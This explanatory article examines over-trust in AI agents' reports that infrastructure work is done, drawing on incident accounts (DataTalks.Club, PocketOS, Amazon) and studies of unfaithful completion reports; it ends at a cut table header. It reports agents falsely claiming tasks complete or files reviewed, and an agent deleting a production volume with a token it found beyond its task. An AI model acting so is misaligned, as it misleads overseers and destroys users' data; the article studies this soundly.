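# Over-trust in AI agents' reports that infrastructure work is done

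## Delegated infrastructure work and the completion report

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands and calling other software, with few or no human steps in between. Programmers adopted agents early to write code, and people now also give them infrastructure work, such as setting up servers, moving data between machines, arranging backups, and changing the rules on which computers may connect to which. When the agent stops, it writes a completion report stating what it did and that the task is finished. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. Over-trust in a completion report means relying on it more than its reliability and the stakes justify.

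*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. It cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, which found that users delegated a task to its coding agent, Claude Code, in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025. Those figures are over a year old and concern coding, so they give only a rough idea of how common delegation is for servers and backups. Because people describe tasks briefly and in ordinary language, the agent also chooses the method and what to include in its report.

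A completion report is false if the agent's own records or the actual condition of the system contradict it, regardless of cause or intent. This failure is different from the accidents that get most of the publicity, in which an agent deletes something that nobody asked it to delete. An agent can wipe a database and report the deletion accurately, or leave every file intact and wrongly report that a backup exists. Mittal and colleagues, who sorted 6,623 complaints about agents from Reddit posts, also separate the two failures, classing reports of actions never taken as misrepresentation and drastic actions taken without asking as overstepped authority.

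### One job in four steps

Suppose the owner of a small online shop keeps her orders in a database on a rented server and types "set up nightly database backups" to an AI agent. Her request leaves out most of the details, including where the copies should go, how long to keep them and what sort of loss they should guard against.

The next stage, execution, consists of tool calls. A tool call is a single instruction from the model to other software, such as "run this command" or "read this file", and the model receives the result before it continues. The program that passes calls and results between the model and the other software is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "the agent" as the harness and the model working together. For the shop, the agent writes a short script that copies the database into one file, encrypts the file and uploads it to online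 storage. It schedules the script to run on the server at 02:00 and runs it once by hand. It also generates an encryption key and saves it in a folder on the same server. Depending on the settings, the agent may need a person's approval before it takes some of these actions. The record of all the messages, tool calls and results is called the transcript.

The agent then writes a completion report, in which it accurately states that backups now run every night at 02:00, that a test run succeeded and that the encrypted copy is in storage.

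The last step is acceptance, when the owner decides to treat the job as done. She can rely on the message alone, read the transcript, or make an acceptance check, which means examining system state after the work and before accepting it. System state is the actual condition of the servers, files, schedules and databases, as opposed to what anyone has written about them. Anthropic illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

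The transcript is better evidence than the report because it contains what the commands returned. But it is tedious to read, as Mittal and colleagues point out, and it stops at the last command. The shop's transcript ends in the afternoon, so it doesn't show what happened at 02:00. Even an owner who approved every command has only agreed to let the agent try them, and she still hasn't checked the results.

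Accepting a completion report also affects later work. Yang and colleagues note that an agent resuming the work in a later session depends on the records of earlier sessions. If the owner asks next month for a move to a new server, the agent that does the move may proceed as if good backups exist.

### The infrastructure terms

The shop's agent set up the server by hand, one command at a time. Many organisations keep a written description of their infrastructure instead. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's glossary entry *Infrastructure as Code (IaC)* defines the term as the practice of storing the definition of infrastructure in one or more files. Anyone can then read the files, compare versions and rebuild the same infrastructure.

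Terraform, a program from HashiCorp, reads such files and changes the real servers, networks and databases to match them. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes the basic commands. The plan command compares the files with the real infrastructure and lists the changes needed to make the infrastructure match, without making them. The apply command creates a new plan, displays it and carries it out once a person confirms, unless someone has told it to skip the confirmation. It can also carry out exactly the changes in a previously saved plan. The destroy command asks for confirmation too, then deletes everything that the current Terraform project manages but nothing outside it.

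Terraform keeps a record, called the Terraform state file, that matches each entry in the configuration files with a real machine. This record can differ from system state, which is what is true of the infrastructure. Normally Terraform refreshes the record from the real infrastructure before every plan. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that operators of large systems often turn the refresh off because it takes too long, and Terraform then treats the stored record as the truth. HashiCorp's *State* says that by default the file is named terraform.tfstate and is stored in the folder where someone ran Terraform. On a second computer without that file, Terraform has no record that the existing servers belong to the project, so its plan will propose building them all again.

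A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. The cloud provider's system usually makes it and keeps it in the same account as the original. A scheduled job is a command that a computer runs automatically at set times, like the shop's 02:00 script. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, by convention 0 if it met no error and another number if it did.

Scripts and agents rely heavily on exit codes, but a 0, which signals success, can be misleading. When a script feeds the output of one program into another, the common command shells by default report only the exit code of the last program. For example, if the program copying a database loses its connection halfway, the program compressing the copy may still process what it received and finish without an error. The script then returns 0 and leaves a correctly named file that contains only half the data.

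### Three meanings of "done"

"Done" can mean three different things about the shop's backups, and they are easy to confuse.

Did the agent take the action? Yes. It wrote the script, put it in the timetable and uploaded a file.

The action also produced the intended state. The job runs at 02:00, and every morning the storage holds a new, complete copy of the database.

That state does not serve its purpose. The owner wants backups so that she can get her orders back if she loses the server, but the only key to the backup files is on that server. If its disk fails, she will lose the key along with the database, and she will have a month of backups in storage that she cannot open.

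The misplaced key is a silent defect, a fault that produces no error message and passes the checks that someone ran. Even a trial restore on the shop's own server would succeed, because the key is on that server. Finding the fault requires a restore test, which means rebuilding the data from the backup in a separate place and examining the result.

It is arguable whether the agent's message is a false completion report. Each sentence in it is true, but the message wrongly implies that the shop now has backups it can use. The line between state and purpose also depends on how the request is worded. If the owner had asked for backups that she could restore on a new machine, the missing key would count as a failure to reach the intended state.

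Documented cases fall at each of the three points, though most come from software development rather than server administration. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit post by a user who found that an agent had left one of 15 files untouched despite reporting otherwise, so the action itself was missing. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health result was genuine but belonged to an older version. The agent had acted, but later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started, so the intended state didn't exist.

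Another of their cases most resembles the shop's backups. An agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The default had changed, but the page sent its own limit of 100 with every search, so the new default had no effect on what the user saw.

In the last two cases the agent did real work, and a reader of the transcript would have found evidence of it. Yang and colleagues stress that inaccurate claims commonly appear alongside genuine edits and passing checks. Proof that an agent worked on the right task is therefore weak evidence that the result is useful.

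### Why faults in infrastructure stay hidden

People test much delegated work within minutes, simply by using it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported repairing a program's database so that the tables the program needed would exist when it started. The user restarted the server and got the same errors about missing tables. The new code had discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment.

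Normal use doesn't show whether a backup works. A shop with perfect backups and a shop with none look the same until a disk fails. Alerts have the same problem, since an alert that can never fire and an alert with nothing to report are both silent. So do firewall rules, which determine the connections a machine will accept. If a rule meant to keep strangers out does nothing, customers connect just as before, and the failure shows when a stranger tries to connect. A backup failure discovered late also can't be repaired, because nobody can go back and copy last week's database.

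Faults are dangerous in the protective parts of infrastructure, which do nothing visible until something else goes wrong. Many other faults show at once. For example, if a web server fails to start, the owner sees a blank page in her browser.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of agent failure. Users expected the kinds they rated more severe to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). This is only modest evidence, because just 14 to 17 people rated each kind and the ratings reflect impressions rather than measured damage.

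### Over-trust and justified reliance

None of this makes it a mistake to accept a report without checking. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The review calls it overtrust when trust exceeds the automation's capability and distrust when it falls short. Distrust does harm too, because people who distrust a capable system give up its benefits.

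Their scheme sets trust against capability. For infrastructure the stakes have to come in as well, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the chance that a report is wrong in a way that matters, *L* the loss if nobody finds out in time, *d* the chance that a particular check would find the fault, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent tells a business owner it has set up backups of her orders. If 2% of the agent's reports are seriously wrong, a restore test would catch 90% of the faults, and losing the orders would mean 200 hours of work, the test's expected saving is 0.02 × 0.9 × 200, or 3.6 hours. A two-hour test is therefore worth running. If the same agent sets up a scratch server that she will delete on Friday, and she would lose at most three hours to a fault, the expected saving drops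 to about three minutes and a two-hour test is not worthwhile. Although the agent is equally reliable in both cases, accepting its report without testing is over-trust for the backups and justified reliance for the scratch server.

The *d* in the formula, the chance that a check reveals the problem, is easy to forget. Running the backup script again and seeing another exit code of 0 takes almost no effort, but it has no chance of revealing the misplaced key, so it is useless as a check on the key.

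Research on older automation has two terms for how people come to check too little. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system, typically after it has worked well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds it where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is acting on an automated system's output, or failing to act because the system gave none, without seeking other evidence. Usage varies somewhat. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, ties automation bias to incorrect advice and treats missing advice as a separate kind of error.

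Calling someone complacent requires some idea of how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a standard for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to how operators divide their attention and calculating the best rate of looking at the automated task. The sum above gives a rough standard for the shop. An owner who checked the server after the agent's first ten jobs but accepts the backup job without looking at it is complacent, given what she stands to lose. Deleting her old hand-made copies because the agent has reported new ones would then be automation bias.

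## How the review step disappears: the DataTalks.Club deletion

On the night of 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, went through the night decision by decision in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published in his newsletter as alexeyondata. He added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Both accounts are his own, and they differ in places.

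The deletion was a mistake, and neither account shows the agent falsely reporting that work was complete. The case is useful because Grigorev had several chances to check the system itself, and he recorded what he relied on instead each time.

### The decisions, one by one

Grigorev was moving the website of a second project to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. He already ran the course platform there through Terraform, and he wanted to add the new site to the same Terraform project. The agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He weighed that small saving and his familiarity with the setup (he teaches Terraform), but not the risk that a mistake on the new site could affect the whole course platform. The agent's advice was right, so too much deference to it doesn't fully explain what happened.

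At about 10 p.m. he let the agent run Terraform's plan command and then apply. He had recently changed laptops, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one, but he assumed it was in online storage. He relied on his memory of the setup instead of listing what Terraform had on record, which would have taken seconds and returned an empty list.

Without that record, Terraform proposed to build everything again. Grigorev expected five or six new resources, but the agent told him it needed to create a hundred. The apply began while he was still taking this in, because he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests. He stopped it and asked why there were so many, and the agent's answer led him to the missing file. By then the apply had created some duplicates, which he could have prevented by reading the plan before allowing it to run. His review still partly worked,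 because he knew roughly how many resources to expect.

Grigorev then asked the agent to identify the new resources and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. "That sounded correct," he writes, and neither account mentions him reading a list. He could have checked a list against the AWS console, where a database's creation time, for example, would distinguish a new copy from the original. The agent may well have sorted the resources correctly, but he could not tell that from a one-line summary.

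While the agent worked, Grigorev went to his old computer, packed the Terraform folder into an archive and brought it to the new laptop. He wrongly thought the cleanup had finished, though he had no completion report, and pointed the agent to the archive for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, and the production state file replaced the one in the working folder, which had covered only that evening's resources. Grigorev didn't notice. He could have seen duplicates still waiting for deletion in AWS and, after the unpacking, the course database in the state file. In the interview he singles out this moment: "I thought it was done. I could have checked."

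Some of the duplicates were awkward to delete individually, so the agent proposed Terraform's destroy command, arguing that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and it would have been sound with the state file he believed was in place. But the production state file was there instead, so the command covered the whole platform. Terraform's usual confirmation step would have shown him his production database among the resources to delete, but his timeline describes the command as auto-approved, which left him with only the agent's reason for running it.

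He discovered the damage when he opened the course website and it didn't load. At first he was calm, Rootly reports, because he knew that AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. The AWS event log showed the latest backup, but he couldn't open it. The nightly backups had run as scheduled, but deleting the database had also deleted its automated snapshots, and he hadn't known that it would. An ordinary trial restore would not have warned him, because it would have succeeded while the original database was still running. He needed to ask which copies would survive if the database was deleted.

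Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. The support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He then counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers and saw the homework back on the site. This is good evidence that the restore worked, although only an earlier count could show that no rows were missing. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, and he has set up a daily restore test. Second-hand accounts of the incident can be unreliable. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an AI-generated OECD entry, lists the data as lost and omits the restoration.

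### Plan, command and result

"Review" covers three separate acts in this story, and doing one of them doesn't make up for skipping another.

Reviewing a plan means judging proposed changes before any of them happen. It works best when the reviewer already has an expectation, as Grigorev did of five or six resources. But a plan is only as accurate as the information behind it. Terraform's plan that evening followed correctly from an empty record, so it didn't match the infrastructure that actually existed.

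Grigorev saw the "terraform destroy" command coming and let it go ahead. The text of a command may reveal very little about its effect. "terraform destroy" reads the same whether the state file covers a few duplicates or an entire business, so someone who read it carefully but didn't know the file had been swapped could easily have approved it.

Reviewing the result of the cleanup would have meant listing what remained in AWS before starting the next step. This check would have come after the deletions but before the destroy command, so it could still have saved the database.

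People seem to treat plans and commands differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to run something. The gap suggests that people read plans and engage with them, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because it contains an error. Neither figure measures how often users look at the system after the work is done.

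### Five ways to lose a review

Automatic approval removed Grigorev's chance to stop the first apply in time. Many other users also let agents act without approval. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either used this mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can.

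OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a "sizable minority" of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and people granted more autonomy as they gained experience, so inexperience doesn't explain the habit. Some of that trust may be justified.

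Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used a classifier by default, a model that checks each action in place of the user. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. A script that runs every night without causing damage but fails to back anything up doesn't fit any of these categories. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

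A person can also keep the prompts on and stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of prompts, while the company's August figure is 97%. These percentages don't by themselves show that users have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt would still approve nearly all of them.

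The August article also reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own systems and had little to lose, so owners of real servers may do better. Anthropic also ran the study to compare people with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline over a session is stronger evidence, because the test environment was equally artificial throughout.

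Review is also lost when the agent that does the work is the only source of information about it. In Grigorev's cleanup, the agent decided which resources were duplicates, deleted them and told him so. If it had mistaken a production server for a duplicate, the list, the deletions and the report would all have reflected the same mistake, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Asking the agent whether it was sure would have added little, because independent evidence had to come from AWS.

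The user may also be away while the agent works. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents this as a drawback because users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Automatic review is appealing in large part because it removes these interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with automatic review than in manual mode. Nuro, one of the companies in Anthropic's August article, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers receive finished code to review in the morning.

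That can be sensible if somebody does the morning review. But a person who comes back to finished work has missed the small surprises along the way, such as a hundred resources where six were expected, and has to rely more on the closing report. Grigorev missed the crucial file swap after being away only long enough to pack a folder.

Finally, a review can disappear because it is nobody's job. Grigorev ran the platform alone, so no colleague would have asked to see the plan. In larger organisations, having colleagues helps only if one of them is responsible for accepting the result. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is one person's impression. In *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), Ian Pay of ICAEW, the British accountancy body, recommends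 handling agents somewhat like employees, with access controls and segregation of duties, an old accounting rule that the person who makes a payment can't also sign it off.

### PocketOS, where there was nothing to accept

On 24 April 2026, two months after the DataTalks.Club deletion, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for their bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix the problem, it deleted a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

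To do this it needed an API token, a password that programs use, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage. One command deleted the production volume and its attached backups in nine seconds.

An acceptance check would not have helped, because the agent was still working and there was no result to accept yet. Crane also had no plan to read and received no warning. Narrower permissions might have stopped the deletion, since a token limited to the staging environment would have failed on a production volume. A recent backup outside the volume would have let him restore quickly, but the latest one he could find was three months old.

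Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main facts. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. He also explains that customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through Railway's website, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

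Railway recovered the data from its own systems. Early press reports, such as HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, put the loss at three months of records, which was Crane's position before the recovery. Tom's Hardware (2026) later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this answer as the agent's testimony against itself, but someone still has to check it against the transcript, as with any completion report. The transcript can confirm that the agent never looked up which environments used the volume, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent chose to delete anything.

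### Amazon's incidents and its replies

In December 2025, an AI agent contributed to an outage at Amazon without triggering the company's peer review. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, relying on four unnamed people. According to TechRadar's summary of that story, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, a 13-hour interruption followed after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, resolve a problem "without intervention". Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reports that significant changes normally needed approval from several people. But Kiro worked with the permissions of the engineer in charge, which were wider than they should have been, so it could act without the usual sign-off.

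In its reply, Amazon disputes the emphasis and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. It says the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The company calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It also says it has since added mandatory peer review for production access.

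In March 2026, a separate set of outages hit Amazon's shopping site. During one of them, users filed more than 22,000 problem reports with the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. The public evidence doesn't show whether the deletion was meant to protect the tools' reputation or to correct a mistaken draft.

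Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is right, it is the closest of Amazon's cases to over-trust in an agent's report, because the engineer acted on a statement about the system without checking the system itself.

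The changes to review are also disputed. Rogelberg cites a reported plan to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denies that any such requirement exists. Other outlets, citing internal documents, describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* quotes the reset's aim as adding "controlled friction", and NDTV reports that engineers must document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them. The reset and the denial are compatible if the extra reviews depend on the system's importance, not on whether AI helped.

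### Who was at fault

Grigorev told Rootly that he saw the destroy command and didn't stop it, and he blames himself rather than Claude. Amazon also blames user error, though in its case the company that made the tool is faulting a person who used it. Gizmodo objects that although a human could have made the same mistake, an agent made it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, scorns Amazon's published corrections and thinks they have moved from informing people to "coping".

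Others blame the design of the tools. Crane argues that the safeguards Cursor advertised were only written instructions to the model, which it did not follow. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such disasters "tool failures" and thinks people should be able to delegate database work safely. He was writing for Prisma, which makes database tools and stands to gain from this view.

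The hosting companies' defaults are the third target of criticism. Crane criticizes Railway most harshly, for deleting data immediately and storing the backups with the original. Grigorev likewise did not know that AWS would delete his snapshots along with the database, though AWS told him that the request had clearly asked it to delete everything.

These explanations are compatible. Grigorev could have stopped the deletion, but he is probably also right that he would never have unpacked a production state file into that folder and then run destroy if he had been working by hand. The repairs are better evidence of what went wrong than the statements about blame. Railway changed its API within days, which would be odd if the user alone were at fault. Amazon attributed its December incident to access controls and then added a human review.

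Calling the deletion "user error" also doesn't help much, because it suggests that people should be more careful, and Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through even early in a session. Grigorev doesn't rely on care alone, and for anything serious he advises keeping agents away from production altogether, since a capable agent that can't run one command may find another with the same effect. He decided that a fully separate AWS account was too much trouble for his own small site, and he accepts the remaining risk.

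## How often completion reports are wrong, and in what ways

Deletions like those at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS make the news because the damage is obvious, but false completion reports seldom do. Most evidence on how common false reports are therefore comes from logs of real coding sessions and from staged tests in which researchers know what the agent did. The figures range from about 2% to more than 80%, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

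### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed classification of these errors, using SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. They looked for cases in which a user disputed a claim in an agent's report and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They found 395 such claims, set aside 56 that they couldn't settle from the records, and sorted the other 339 into four categories and eleven subtypes.

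Overstated success is by far the largest category, with 235 claims, or 69.3%. In 110 of them the agent said that everything was finished when a required part was missing. In 71, the work failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent took a real but intermediate result, such as an edit or a passing test, as proof that the whole thing worked. (A few claims fit two of these descriptions.)

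The repair that left a program without its database tables is an example of the last kind. The agent did add calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and it told the user that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. But the routine threw away every instruction, which the agent discovered only when it re-examined the routine after the user had restarted the server and complained. Listing the tables in the database would have shown within seconds that they were missing.

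In one database migration, the agent's completion report was wrong under one condition. The task was to make sure that tables had the same indexes (structures that let a database find rows quickly) whether the program had newly created, rebuilt or recovered them. Two tests comparing indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." However, if a table already had the new multi-column key, the code stopped before the step that adds indexes, so a table with that key but no indexes would have stayed without them. This could easily have gone unnoticed, because such a table usually produces no error message and still returns correct answers, only more slowly.

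The other three categories are smaller. Misreported observations account for 45 claims (13.3%). In one session, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". Those lines showed that the checker had examined 236 files, but the agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error. Another agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

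In 28 claims (8.3%), the agent credited real work or real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent said its fix was already in a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program, but the project had merged that request more than an hour before the fix existed. This category also includes the service reported as "deployed and healthy" based on an older version's health result. The remaining 42 claims (12.4%) were faulty technical explanations, such as a guess about the cause of a fault that the agent presented as fact.

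These proportions cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so a backup key stored on the wrong server would seldom be counted. Claude models produced about 95% of the SWE-chat responses whose model is known, so other companies' agents may err in different proportions.

Errors take time to fix even when someone catches them. Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the first report to the last activity that dealt with the problem. On average, the user wrote 4.3 further messages and the agent made 35 more tool calls. Recorded agent time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6 minutes, but the slowest tenth of cases took more than 32. These figures exclude the time users spent reading, testing and typing. Dissatisfaction appeared in 40% of users' messages, compared with 18% in other sessions.

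One of the longer repairs began when an agent reported "Done" after merging changes, passing 225 tests and pushing the result to the wrong repository. The user noticed because the original pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's next push also went to the wrong place, and it took more investigation to find that the pull request was tracking a contributor's fork. The averages include only problems that somebody challenged, so they don't reflect the consequences of discovering a bad backup after the original data is gone.

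### Signals that mislead the agent

Some false reports start with a result that the agent misreads. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had lost his files while moving them to a new folder. He wrote that the command to create the folder failed, but the agent recorded it as successful and went on to move the files. Windows then took the missing folder's name as a new name for each file, so each file overwrote the one before. Listing the parent folder would have exposed the mistake before any file moved.

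Many websites respond to a failed or expired login with an ordinary page and the usual success code. An agent that checks only whether a page came back can therefore report that it has signed in when it has received only the login form.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) set traps of this sort deliberately in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They ran each of 519 tasks on seven websites they controlled, once normally and once after a change that a competent user could work around. They judged each run by the data stored on the website at the end, regardless of what the agent claimed. In one group of changes, the website returned a success response but saved nothing. Six browser agents encountered this false response in 504 of their 3,114 altered runs and failed 70% of those 504. In a typical failure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product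 return, received the false confirmation and declared the run finished without checking the order's status.

Between 54% and 85% of the altered runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. An agent can declare a run finished without claiming success, so these are not strictly rates of false success reports. The changes were also meant to cause trouble. People coped with them better than the agents did. Their first-attempt success rate fell by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, while the agents' rate fell by an average of 22.9 points on the full set.

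The forged confirmations matter for infrastructure because ordinary systems produce false confirmations by accident. For example, a backup script can return 0, which signals success, after copying only half a database. The transcript would show that the backup succeeded, so the owner would have to check the backup itself.

### Claiming to have read every file

Agents also write misleading reports when nothing has deceived them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with OverclaimBench, a set of five long but possible tasks. Each task gives an agent a collection of files to review and asks it to report how it scoped the review. One task is a review of a Terraform configuration. The others are a security audit of a billing service, a release check for a payments service, a set of mathematical proofs to vet and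 a software team's backlog to turn into a plan. In every task, the files fit within the amount of text each model can take in at once, so a lack of room could not explain an incomplete review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. The researchers used the transcripts to determine which files the agent had opened in each run. They counted a file as opened if the agent received even one line found in no other file. An AI judge then compared the agent's final report with the list of opened and unopened files.

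The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). It admitted this in 152 of them, did not mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. The last two groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 misled only by falsely claiming a complete review, which it did in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it failed to mention the gap in another 54. Checking Grok's reports only for false statements would therefore miss most of the misleading ones.

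Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task to see whether the unread files mattered. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. They missed more because the agents had read less, not because of the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

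Even runs in which the agent opened every file missed about a third of the defects, and in 17.8% of those runs the agent had read less than half of the lines. "I reviewed all the files" may therefore mean only that the agent opened each one, which is a poor reason to trust the configuration.

The headline rates apply to demanding reviews, and Smyth and colleagues warn against extending them to all agent tasks. They made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse.

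### Why the percentages differ so much

For ordinary work, the best estimate again comes from Yang and colleagues. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the share of reports containing a false claim may be lower. The published accuracy figures for their automated detector imply that about one in five of the 2,356 claims they could settle was unfaithful.

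A count of severe cases found a much lower rate, 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The count covered 8,600 coding sessions, only some of them from SWE-chat. An AI judge looked for sessions in which the agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was. A misstatement counted as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as hiding the loss of a database or putting untested code into live use. A second model then argued against each severe verdict.

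In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of those episodes, or about 3,640. At most 18% of the sessions therefore contained such a misreport, and fewer if some sessions had several. The count leaves out false reports that nobody challenged.

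Misreporting made up a growing share of these complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, even as complaints of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of user messages. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that agents are getting better at coding but no better at describing what they did. When Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents built into code editors and agents run from the command line, the upward trend wasn't statistically significant in either group. Command-line sessions had a higher share of misreporting (26.66% against 20.36%) and became more common over the period, which could account for part of the rise.

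The last group of figures covers only tasks that agents failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used results from two simulated environments whose software checks the final state of the data. In tau2-bench, where agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, they announced success in 616 of 1,730 failures. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps such as email and payments, they recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failures. That result comes from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and from only two agent designs. Advani left out two other designs because they recorded success whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

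| Evidence | What the percentage is a share of | What it counts | Result |
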